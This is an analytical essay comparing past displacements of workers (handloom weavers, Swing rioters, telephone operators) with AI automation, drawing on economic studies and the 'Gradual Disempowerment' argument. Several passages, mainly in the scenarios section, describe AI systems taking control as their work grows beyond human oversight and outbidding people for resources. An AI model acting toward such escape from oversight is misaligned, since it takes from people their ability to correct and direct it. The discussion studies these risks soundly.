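# Where past displacements of human groups differ from AI replacing human work

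## Displaced groups in history and the claim that AI could replace human work

A group is displaced when it loses work, income or influence because other people or machines now do what it did. Such losses have taken different forms. In the first half of the nineteenth century, factories with power looms pushed the price of cloth so low that British handloom weavers, who worked at home, could no longer live on what they earned. Farm workers were once most of the workforce nearly everywhere and are now a few per cent of it in rich countries, where tractors, harvesters and fertiliser let a small number of people feed everyone else. Telephone operators, most of them young women, connected calls by hand until telephone companies installed automatic exchanges over several decades of the twentieth century. The British landed aristocracy lost rents, and its hold on Parliament weakened through the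 nineteenth and early twentieth centuries as industry outgrew agriculture and more people got the vote.

In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), people cite past displacements as precedents for what AI will do. Some of these cases support optimism and others pessimism. The grandchildren of farm workers took jobs in factories and offices and mostly lived better than their grandparents had, but many weavers never got back what they lost.

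Neither precedent includes obsolescence, the extreme case of displacement, in which no one has an economic reason to use what the group offers. Weavers' skill came close to obsolescence, but weavers themselves did not, because they could still earn a little by digging, carrying or minding a machine. It is an open question whether AI could make people in general nearly obsolete too.

### Income and influence

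Work, income and influence usually go together, but people can lose one and keep another. An American telephone operator whose exchange was automated in the 1930s lost her job but could still vote. Many British aristocratic families stayed rich long after they had stopped governing. A household notices lost income within weeks, but it may not notice lost influence until it wants something and finds that others can ignore it.

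Influence depends a good deal on leverage, meaning a group's ability to withhold something others need, such as labour, taxes, military service or votes. Two households may have the same income, one from wages and the other from a government payment. If the first stops cooperating, its employer loses output and the government loses tax revenue, whereas nobody loses anything if the second does. The second household's only leverage over the people who pay it is its vote. So a payment can fully replace a lost wage and still leave the recipient with less influence.

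Losses can also be absolute or relative. A group suffers an absolute loss when it is worse off than before, and a relative loss when its share of the total shrinks. Suppose people receive 60 of every 100 units that a country produces. If output rises tenfold and they receive 120 of the 1,000 units, their income has doubled but their share has fallen from 60% to 12%. The smaller share perhaps matters little if the other 88% is spent on yachts, but if it is spent on buying land and influencing legislation, people may be unable to afford land or influence laws even with twice their former income.

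### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could take influence away from people in general without a sudden takeover or a plot among machines. It begins by observing that economies, cultures and states mostly deliver what people want, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy, and unintentionally because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. The paper puts more weight on this dependence than on elections or boycotts.

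In their example, farmers, drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mostly out of self-interest, and customers can pay for it mainly because they do paid work too. Consumer spending is about 70% of output in the United States. The labour share, the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital, has stayed near 60% for over a century in the series they cite, though some other series show a fall since about 2000.

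AI could end the dependence on human work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes or arithmetic and left the rest to people. For example, a calculator does the sums, but someone has to know which sums to do. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, suggest that AI could do both parts across nearly all mental work. Employers would have strong reasons to let it. A person takes years to train and can't be copied, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing capacity it runs on. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not. Some of the damage might come before AI can do the work, because students and employers who expect a skill to become worthless will stop paying to acquire it.

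Culture depends on people in a similar way. Customs and ideologies spread through human minds, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens if AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read much of what circulates. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example, Sydney, the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. The harm was slight, but the personality persisted partly because machines reproduce it easily. States also need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, but a government that drew its revenue from AI companies and used machines for force would need far fewer of them.

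Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, culture and the state can spread harm as readily as they correct it. Voters can rein in companies, and public opinion can rein in governments, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one of the three can also create a problem in another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, household budgets would recover, but citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it, so the state would gain power over them as they lost theirs over it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore consider it likely that all three will drift away from human control together, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

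Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher version of that end state. In the milder one, people live comfortably on share ownership or transfers, while AI systems direct most economic activity towards ends of little use to humans. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who may have better tools and wider audiences than ever for their art and languages but still have little influence within the modern state. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable in an economy that looks rich.

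This argument depends first on whether institutions serve people because they depend on them, rather than because of law, habit or conscience. Kulveit and colleagues say that the importance of this dependence is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen it absent. That is fair, but it also means that nobody can test the claim directly. The nearest evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. Even those states employ human soldiers and clerks, so their dependence on people is reduced but not gone.

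*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, sometimes without stating it, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. But AI development needs investors, power stations, chip factories and some political calm, and households that could no longer buy goods or voters in revolt would disrupt all of these. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that competition would keep development going, since a state that slowed down would fear falling behind one that did not. They think people can still intervene, for example by requiring human oversight or taxing AI revenue, but they regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

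### What AI systems can do in late 2026

AI systems are strongest where a computer can check the answer. In November 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a program verifies each step. AI systems are much weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Results on everyday work inside AI companies fall somewhere between. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents, programs that carry out a task over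 many steps, finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports. OpenAI warned that part of the gain may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. People who delegate work usually want a higher success rate, and Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. None of these figures covers physical work.

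Full automation, in which machines can do every economically useful task at least as well as people, is a hypothesis. Experts' dates for it range from the next few years to the middle of the century or later, and some doubt that it will come at all. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets the nearest company target, which is narrower than full automation: an automated AI researcher, under human supervision, by March 2028.

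Much of the disagreement is about whether AI's gains on easily checked tasks carry over to other tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that progress has sped up since 2024 on several measures, but cautions that tasks whose answers are hard to verify may not have seen the same speed-up. Naam makes a similar argument against the AI Futures Project, whose original fast scenario had AI completing several-month software tasks by now. He estimates that the scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks AI can complete by more than a hundredfold. He concedes that this gap is only about seven doublings, which AI would close in a little over two years at the recent pace on METR's benchmark of roughly one doubling every four months. His case for a long delay therefore depends less on the size of the gap than on his finding that task lengths inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than that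 between June and October, and five months of data from one company are weak evidence for a trend in either direction.

### Three scenarios

Under partial automation, machines do many tasks and people are still needed for others. This is the present situation, even where AI has advanced furthest. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded researchers there use the models mostly as assistants and seldom as replacements. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

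Under full automation with human owners, machines can do everything, but some people can still give them orders and expect the machines to carry them out. The owners might be a few shareholders, a government or the whole population, and life would differ enormously between those cases.

Kulveit and colleagues are most concerned about full automation with AI systems in control. They note that earlier debate focused on power concentrating among a few people, and add that it could pass to the AI systems themselves if AI labour becomes too fast, large and complex for anyone to oversee. Legal owners would then have little control. Society could easily cross from human ownership into this scenario without noticing. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) offer a usable way to locate the border in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, arguing that handing decisions to machines does not by itself disempower people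 as long as they can replace the system or revise the arrangement. In their view, disempowerment becomes permanent when no realistic way back remains, even if people survive and prosper materially.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises the work of the philosopher Bales, who distinguishes three ways people could lose control to AI. AI systems could actively exercise power over people, undermine people's ability to get what they want, or simply come to play the main part in deciding the future. The third requires no hostility and is currently the most disputed. In *AI #197*, thezvi opposes giving the future over to AI but expects very strong pressure to do so once anyone builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, because the known alternatives would look worse.

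The families of farm workers did well because other parts of the economy, called refuge sectors, still needed human labour and could take in displaced workers. These were first factories, then offices, shops and hospitals. That lesson may carry over to partial automation, provided that such a sector exists and people can reach it in time. It would not carry over to full automation, because machines could do the refuge sector's work as well as any newcomer, whoever controlled them. People might still earn something, depending on how scarce the machines were, but the history of farming gives no reason to expect it.

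If human owners stay in charge, a person who holds shares in AI companies would be somewhat like an aristocratic landlord, able to live well without working or governing, while a person without shares would have no such protection. Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, points out that English landowners started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, so owning capital may not be enough when the economy around its owners grows quickly. The comparison is weaker still if AI systems are in control. A landlord kept his estate because judges and constables, who were people and mostly accepted the rules of property, upheld his title to it. Korinek and Stiglitz consider a future in which people are too weak to preserve property rights at all. In that future, shares would protect their holder only as long as the AI systems running the courts honoured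 them.

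## How to compare a past displacement with AI

People usually cite a precedent as a finished lesson: displaced workers find other work, say, or fighting machines is hopeless. The lesson may be wrong about the past. It may also be right about the past for reasons that no longer apply. Anyone can test it in five steps:

1. Check that the lesson is true of the past.
2. Name the mechanism, meaning who did what, and why, to produce the outcome.
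3. List the conditions that the mechanism needed.
4. Ask whether each condition holds under partial automation, under full automation with human owners, and with AI systems in control.
5. Keep the lesson, amend it or drop it, separately for each scenario.

Many arguments skip from the first step to the last, inferring that displaced office workers will prosper because farm workers' families did. One reason those families did well was that other sectors hired displaced workers. Another was that cheaper food left every household with more to spend. Full automation would leave no sectors for displaced workers to move into, but it might make goods even cheaper, which would help anyone with some income to buy them. How far the farm example applies to AI therefore depends on how much each mechanism contributed.

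### Was resistance to machines futile?

The lesson that resistance is futile comes mostly from the Luddites. Starting in 1811, textile workers in the English Midlands broke knitting frames at night in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. In 1812 Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, attacked shearing machinery, and crowds in Lancashire attacked mills with power looms. The government sent thousands of soldiers, Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, and the authorities hanged more than a dozen men at York in January 1813. The risings mostly ended that year, and textile machinery kept spreading.

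It is less clear what the Luddites were resisting. The knitting frame was already two centuries old, and the Midlands workers complained mainly about low pay and employers who used the frame to make shoddy goods. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two co-authors think writers have greatly exaggerated how much the Luddites and the Swing rioters of 1830 to 1832 feared being replaced by machines.

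The Swing riots make a better test because they broke out in some villages and not in others. Threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks, supplied up to half of farm labourers' winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began smashing the machines. More than 3,000 riots followed across 45 counties, many announced by threatening letters from a mythical Captain Swing. The army put down the unrest, with some help from the return of spring work. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted.

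In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the English riots of 1830 to 1832. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, added official farm surveys, and matched the results to 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of the parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of the others. Because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which could distort this comparison, Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, although they had not had less unrest before 1830.

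This is good evidence that the machines caused riots, and a fair answer to Mokyr on the Swing riots, but it doesn't reliably show how many riots each machine caused. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had appeared in the advertisements, so the data miss most machines. The simple comparison gives about 0.4 extra riots per machine, while the comparison by soil gives more than six.

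In *Rage Against the Machines* (2017), the discussion paper from which the article grew, Voth and Caprettini counted advertisements for threshing and mowing machines between 1832 and 1853, after the riots. They included only parishes within 35 kilometres of an attack, to compare similar wheat country. A parish at the average distance from an attack adopted 42% more of the machines than a parish that had suffered one. The historian Eric Hobsbawm had already argued in 1952 that the labourers of 1830 were the most effective machine-breakers of all, because threshing machines never came back on the old scale.

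This analysis calls for caution because the later journal article leaves it out and its measure depends on what sellers chose to print. A farmer whose neighbour had lost a barn to arson may have chosen not to mention his machine. Voth and Caprettini also found fewer inventors near the riots, but they excluded parishes around 15 manufacturing centres, which produced about three-quarters of the country's patents, so this finding comes from places where relatively little invention took place.

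The rioters also got many farmers to agree to a minimum wage. The Duke of Wellington's government fell at the height of the unrest, and the economists Aidt and Franck argue that the riots helped to pass the Reform Act of 1832, though the act did not give farm labourers the vote.

Resistance did not stop mechanisation in England, but it probably slowed it for two decades in the places where people resisted. Any lesson drawn from this history for AI needs to account for that probable slowdown.

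### Carrying the amended lesson over to AI

Farmers probably decided that a machine was not worth the risk of a fire. Caprettini and Voth (2018) report in a policy brief, *Rage against the machines*, that farmers near the riots also avoided other new machines. Fear could deter an owner only if rioters could reach him and his machine, and if he could manage without it. Farmers could manage while hand threshers were cheap and competitors in quieter counties were not yet driving them out of business.

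The first condition mostly fails under partial automation. An AI system runs in a data centre that may be a thousand miles from the office where it replaces workers, and a clerk cannot damage it by breaking a laptop. Workers can still resist in other ways. Film and television writers struck in 2023 partly to win rules on AI, and they had leverage because studios still needed scripts. The second condition is also weaker than it was. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) reports a colleague's remark that abandoning the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, would not have crashed the stock market. Abandoning AI might, because investors have staked so much on it. Governments and pension funds would lose money along with the owners, so resisters can expect more opponents than a Kentish labourer had.

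If machines can do everything and people still own them, strikes lose their force. Owners can still be ashamed or afraid, and they can lose elections if the elections are real. But the government of 1830 depended on soldiers and militiamen who might have refused an order, and a state with automated police would not face that risk. The lesson of the Swing riots then shrinks to something like "resistance can work through votes and conscience", and the riots are no evidence for that. If AI systems are in control, the lesson no longer applies, because it was about frightening people, in that case farmers.

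Resistance would therefore matter most early, while automation is partial. Unfortunately, people may feel the least need to resist then. In the 2020 article, Caprettini and Voth found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could leave for other work. In their policy brief they add, more tentatively, that generous poor relief also weakened the link. These comparisons are rougher than the one by soil. If they are right, workers who have other work to go to, or a decent payment to live on, tend not to resist, and might miss the period when resistance works.

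*Why do we need social singularity?* expects far more resistance than that. It criticises both *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption pile up until society collapses. It argues that in both, every feedback loop makes matters worse and people watch their own decline without organising against it, unlike societies in earlier upheavals. It expects opposing blocs to form between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people who have lost work or autonomy to it. The "social singularity" of the title is the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development, perhaps before any such system exists.

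The paper cites the Luddites and the Swing rioters but calls their direct impact "often short-lived". The evidence supports a stronger claim for Swing. The paper also predicts that AI will spread at different speeds under American, European and Chinese institutions. The parishes that rioted are a small-scale parallel, though their resistance did not stop farmers elsewhere from adopting threshing machines.

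The critique's historical examples of resistance all come from times when owners and governments needed ordinary people. It does not say under what conditions resistance wins, and it grants that a failed revolt can entrench the powers it opposed. Kulveit and colleagues could accept everything it says about the next decade and still expect people to lose once nobody needs their work. Its criticism is fair against any scenario that moves from partial to full automation without a serious fight, but much weaker against one that starts from full automation.

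### The base-rate argument

Another appeal to history draws on many cases together. Economists and workers have predicted mass unemployment from machines for two centuries, and it has never come. Mint's *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* makes the strong claim that never in modern history has technological progress reduced the overall demand for human labour, and adds that employment in rich countries is near its highest level ever. *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment* (Polemic Paine, 2026), from a pseudonymous newsletter, cites the familiar examples of the Luddites, Keynes's 1930 warning about "technological unemployment", and American farming, whose share of workers fell from about nine in ten in 1790 to under 2% today.

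In 1983 Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote that the fear of machines that had once driven Lancashire weavers to revolt was back, and that there were good reasons to think it would not recede this time. Four decades later it had receded, so anyone who makes the same prediction about AI should be able to explain what Leontief got wrong.

The record is stronger evidence the more independent cases it contains. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if something has failed to happen in n comparable trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is about 1/(n + 2). If each famous warning counts as a trial, there might be 20 of them, and the chance that the next one comes true is 1 in 22. But the warnings are not independent. The Luddites, the economist David Ricardo (who added a chapter on machinery to his book in 1821), the Swing rioters and Marx were all reacting to the same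 British industrialisation. If the trials are instead the big waves of technology, such as steam, farm machinery, electricity and computers, there are about four, and the chance is 1 in 6. Nobody knows the right way to count, and the two estimates differ nearly fourfold.

The rule also assumes that the next trial resembles the earlier ones. Let q be the probability that AI is different, in that it can also do the work to which displaced people would move. Let b be the risk of mass unemployment if AI is like earlier technology, and r the risk if it is not. Then the overall risk is

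(1 − q) × b + q × r.

If b is 5% and r is 50%, figures chosen purely for illustration, the overall risk is 14% when q is 20% and 27.5% when q is 50%. Two centuries of failed predictions are good evidence about b but no evidence about r. They are weak evidence about q, because people like Leontief have wrongly announced a change of cause before, but most of the evidence about q has to come from studying AI. Krugman (2026) makes the same point in *The Economics of Technological Change*, arguing that the history provides context for any scenario about AI but cannot be used to predict what will happen next.

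### Common errors

People tend to choose historical cases that end well. Tooze describes how people who feel uncertain turn to history for a story with an unstated happy ending, such as the defeat of fascism or the nuclear arms race, which governments managed without a nuclear war. He doubts that anyone would invoke these stories so lightly if they had ended in nightmare, and he thinks the comfort they give hides how new the present situation is. None of his examples concerns displaced workers, but the story of the farm workers is comforting in the same way, particularly when writers end it with how the grandchildren fared.

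It helps to choose past cases for what they have in common with AI, whether they ended well or badly. One of the researchers behind Kulveit et al. has published such a list, which includes the end of Tokugawa rule in Japan, the East India Company's government of India, the decline of the British aristocracy, and Norway, which has great oil wealth but did not become a rentier state. Each case can be examined for how and why influence moved as it did. A claim that the present differs from the past needs checking as much as a claim that it repeats the past, and anyone who makes it should be able to name the condition that has changed.

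Another error is to judge how a whole group fared by looking only at those who stayed in the trade. Platypus Economics' *What Bootmakers Can Teach Us About AI* reports research by the economic historian Hillary Vipond on English bootmaking, which employed about 220,000 people in 1851. Sewing machines for heavy leather arrived in the late 1850s, and workers who used them produced more than four times as much as hand workers. In at least one district, thousands of bootmakers went on strike for over a year. Boots became cheaper, people bought more of them, and the number of workers did not fall. This is a counterexample to the belief that saving labour always destroys jobs, though the newsletter claims only that such an outcome is plausible. But the number of workers in a trade can stay level while hand-stitchers in their fifties leave and teenagers come in to run the machines. To judge whether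 the strikers were right to be afraid, we would need to know what happened to them.

Whole societies can make the same mistake about themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* gives an optimistic account of resistance, but it warns that societies which have so far escaped technological traps may have done so partly through luck.

Anyone who assumes full automation can also easily conclude that past displacements teach us nothing about AI. In a clip that Polemic Paine describes, Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, says that practically everyone will become permanently unemployable. He expects AI to match the best human experts in nearly every field by about the end of 2027, with physical work following as fast as companies can build robots. Polemic Paine replies that the men who dug the first railway cuttings could never have foreseen the package holiday. Lin's conclusion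 follows if machines can do the new jobs as well as the old ones, but that is the point in dispute. The package holiday shows that people will want new things, but not whether people or machines will supply them. Both arguments therefore rest on an assumption about whether machines can do the new work.

### Does AI continue old trends or break them?

People who take gradual disempowerment seriously disagree about whether it continues past trends. Some think it does, because rich organisations have long paid for better ways to predict and persuade people, as in targeted advertising, and AI is a stronger tool for the same purpose. Ordinary people's control was also never complete. For example, a majority of voters in a democracy cannot reliably make a particular company switch off a particular data centre, let alone quickly. Others think the decisive change comes when people are no longer needed,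 and that nothing in the historical record resembles it.

Both could be right, because AI's abilities can improve steadily and still cause a sudden break in how much anyone depends on human work. Suppose that machines can do 90% of the tasks in an economy, then 99%, then all of them. A chart of what machines can do would climb smoothly throughout. Up to 99%, though, employers still have to hire people for the remaining tasks, and those people can bargain, strike and pay taxes. At 100%, employers no longer need them. Charting AI's abilities more precisely will therefore not settle the argument. It would help more to know whether machines will remain unable to do the jobs that displaced people move into, and for how long.

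## Where displaced workers went in the past

In past displacements, the new machines could not do the jobs that displaced people or their children moved into. In the late eighteenth century, for example, cotton-spinning machines took over work that women across Britain had done at home, and yarn became much cheaper. This made cloth cheaper, and people bought far more of it. No machine could yet weave well, so merchants took on tens of thousands of extra handloom weavers at good pay, and hand weaving became a refuge sector.

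Displaced workers can also find jobs in an unrelated trade, because a family that spends less on shirts has more money for shoes or newspapers. Either way, they find new work only if buyers spend the money they save on something that still takes human labour, and if the workers can learn the new job. Many of the women who had spun at home probably never replaced that income.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

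The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks, each of which either people or machines perform. In this model, technology changes the wage bill, meaning everything employers pay for work, in three ways. Machines take tasks from people, which lowers the wage bill (the displacement effect). They also make production cheaper, so people buy more and employers need more labour for the tasks machines cannot do (the productivity effect). Finally, firms devise new tasks at which people beat machines, which raises the wage bill again (the new-task effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement). Roughly,

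growth of the wage bill = productivity effect − displacement effect + new-task effect.

Suppose an economy spends the same amount on each of 100 tasks, and people do 60 of them. Wages are then 60% of output. If machines take over six of those tasks, the labour share falls to 54%, and output would have to rise by 11% to keep the wage bill the same. But if the machines do the six tasks 30% more cheaply than people did, output rises by only about 2%, because the saving applies to just 6% of spending. The wage bill falls by about 8%. Later investment would raise output further and might close some of the gap. If firms also create enough new tasks for people to bring the labour share back to 60%, the wage bill ends up about 2% higher than it started.

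In this example, the new tasks matter far more than the cheaper production. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than workers displaces as many of them as a much cheaper machine would, but it leaves buyers with much less extra money to spend on other people's work.

Nobody records tasks directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the size of each effect from industry data, mainly from changes in the share of income that each industry paid to its workers. They concluded that employment in the United States had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement had sped up (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks had appeared, and productivity had grown more slowly. Their method depends on the model being right about why those shares change.

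### New job titles since 1940

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) looked for new work more directly, by comparing successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles from 1930 to 2018. Americans describe their jobs in their own words on the census, and clerks match each answer to the index, which has about 30,000 titles. If enough people write in a title that the index lacks, the Bureau adds it. The researchers discarded new titles that only reworded old ones. The index gained airplane designers in 1950, fingernail technicians in 2000 and wind turbine technicians in 2010.

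Autor and colleagues estimate that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940, including 74% of professionals and 46% of production workers. The Census Bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title, so they assumed that workers in an occupation were spread evenly across its titles. For 1940, they could check this against people's original census answers. Occupations with more new titles did have more people in those titles, but less than proportionately, so 60% may be too high. But the Census Bureau's index of titles keeps many that have died out, which would make the estimate too low.

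The 60% figure is better evidence that people keep finding ways to specialise than that they keep inventing new activities. People often cite it as if most Americans now did things nobody did in 1940, but Autor and colleagues say that new work is often a new specialism within an existing activity, or a niche that has grown large enough to notice. Sommeliers, for example, entered the index in 2010, but waiters had been recommending wine long before that.

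Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since then, most of it has been in well-paid professions, with a smaller share in low-paid services. Workers with degrees moved up into the professional jobs. For people without degrees, low-paid personal and health care replaced most of the new middle-wage work they lost. A sector that takes in displaced workers may therefore have room for everyone and still pay many of them less.

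Autor and colleagues also asked which inventions led to new work, by comparing the text of American patents issued since 1920 with descriptions of jobs. If a patent resembled the tasks workers perform, as a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing did, they counted it as automation. If it resembled what an occupation produces, as a 1999 patent for repairing fingernails did, they counted it as augmentation, meaning that it makes workers' output better or more varied. New job titles appeared where augmentation patents were common. Automation patents did not lead to new titles, and they reduced employment in the occupations they affected. To check that the inventions caused these changes, they repeated the analysis using only the variation in patenting that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and the pattern held.

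Demand also affected how quickly new job titles appeared. They emerged faster in occupations whose customers were growing in number, and more slowly in those exposed to competition from Chinese imports.

On this evidence, other inventions and growing demand created the new jobs commonly credited to automation, which only freed people to fill them. Autor and colleagues also find signs that automation has cut jobs more heavily since 1980 without a matching gain from augmentation, though they warn that their measures are too rough for them to be sure.

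### Telephone operators

National figures cannot show what happened to individual displaced workers. The best evidence on that concerns American telephone operators. In 1920 they made up about 2% of the female workforce and 4% of young, white, American-born women with jobs. Over the next two decades AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, converted exchanges serving over half of the network to dial service. Each exchange switched over in a few minutes, after which callers connected their own local calls.

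Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared similar towns that converted to dial telephone service at different times. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. They studied 2,846 towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had converted by 1940, and measured the effects separately for women who were already telephone operators and girls who reached working age later.

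The women already employed were hard to trace, because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had built online to follow about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. Where they could, they compared each operator with working women of the same age and background in the same neighbourhood. Ten years on, operators whose town had converted were eight percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third. Of those who had been over 25 and would otherwise have had a job, about 7% had none. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. The effects on younger operators' employment were smaller and less certain.

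These averages look modest partly because most operators would have left anyway. Turnover was as high as 40% a year, and many women stopped working when they married. The loss fell mainly on the minority who had made a career of the job. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later, 33 had found work in other industries, and 27 had done neither. Many of the 33 had first been unemployed and were paid less than before.

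Girls who came of age after their town switched to dial telephones did much better than the operators who lost their jobs. The number of young operators in a town fell by 50% to 80% almost immediately, which removed nearly 2% of all young women's jobs there. But the share of young women in work did not fall, because they became typists, secretaries and waitresses instead. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign that wages dropped, though wage records from the period are thin.

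Dial telephones raised productivity little, so cheaper calls cannot explain the new jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. They think businesses found new work for young women because so many were now available. The adjustment was weaker in manufacturing towns and where the Great Depression had cut demand.

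AI may not allow the same adjustment. The young women who came after the operators looked for jobs when office work for women was expanding quickly across the country, and the machine removed only one job in fifty. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that the share of workers directly affected was small compared with what software, robots or AI might reach. If AI took over typing, bookkeeping and customer service in the same few years, a school-leaver who missed out on one would find the others closed too.

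### Losing a long-held job

Much other evidence suggests that losing a long-held job does lasting damage. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) used administrative records from Pennsylvania, where many firms cut staff or closed in the early and mid-1980s. They compared what long-serving workers earned after leaving struggling firms with what they would probably have earned had they stayed. The long-term loss averaged 25% a year. Somebody on course to earn $40,000 would be earning about $30,000, even long after finding another job.

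Earnings began to slip before the layoff. The size of the loss depended only slightly on the worker's age or sex, and more on local conditions and the worker's former industry. In an earlier version of their paper, Jacobson and colleagues noted that losses were large even for people who moved to similar firms. They concluded that these workers had lost something valuable in the old job, which the researchers could not identify.

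One possible explanation for displaced workers' lower earnings is that their old employers paid unusually well. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) tested this on people in Washington State who lost their jobs in the Great Recession. Most of the earnings loss came from lower hourly pay, which recovered slowly. Losing a high-paying employer explained only 17% of the loss.

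The workers Jacobson and colleagues studied lost their jobs because their firms were in trouble, not because machines replaced them. Workers replaced by a machine may do worse, since other employers will be buying the machine too. Age made little difference to the losses in that study, whereas among the operators the older women lost most. Both results make sense if the losses come from giving up years invested in one job. Operators over 25 had usually invested more years than younger ones, and everyone in the Jacobson study had invested many.

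### The handloom weavers

Handloom weavers lost a trade as well as an employer. The historian Eric Hobsbawm put the average weekly wage of a weaver in Bolton, Lancashire, at 33 shillings in 1795, 14 in 1815 and about five and a half around 1830. Prices were much the same around 1830 as in 1795, so most of the fall was a loss of purchasing power.

Handloom weavers' pay fell at first mainly because plain weaving was easy to learn. High pay drew in farm labourers, Irish migrants and, after 1815, discharged soldiers, so merchants could cut what they paid for each piece. The power loom cannot have caused this early fall, because Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,000 in 1820, by which time weavers' pay had already dropped by more than half. A trade that anyone can enter offers work to displaced people, but its wages fall as they crowd in.

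Power looms then made recovery impossible. There were about 100,000 by 1833 and 250,000 by 1850. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the weavers' earlier high wages helped cause this by making it worth inventing a machine to replace them.

At first, the number of cotton handloom weavers kept growing while their pay collapsed. The usual estimates are below 200,000 in 1806, about 240,000 through the 1820s, about 120,000 in 1840 and about 40,000 in 1850. The factories that replaced them hired mostly women and teenagers, including many weavers' children. Older men often kept weaving for less and less money because their other options were worse.

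Some historians, notably Duncan Bythell, think this picture is too bleak. They point out that many weavers were women and children who worked part-time, and that the growing Lancashire towns took in many of those who left. This is probably right for weavers who lived near the factories and were young enough to be hired. But nobody followed individual weavers from one decade to the next, as Feigenbaum and Gross did with operators, so the fall in their numbers could mean that they found better work or that they died while still working as weavers.

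### Engels' pause

The weavers were one trade, but British workers as a whole also seem to have waited a long time to gain from the industrial revolution. Allen called this wait "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, meaning what a wage could buy, rose by only 12%. Someone who started work in 1790 could have spent their whole working life in this period. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

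Allen's explanation is that the new technology needed a lot of capital, which was scarce. Profits took a growing share of income until owners had invested enough to raise the demand for labour. In terms of the formula above, displacement came early and the other two effects came late. *Automation, AI & Work* (Tyson and Zysman, 2022) describes the same lag in more recent automation, where jobs can vanish at once but the gains that offset the losses may take decades and may arise in another part of the country.

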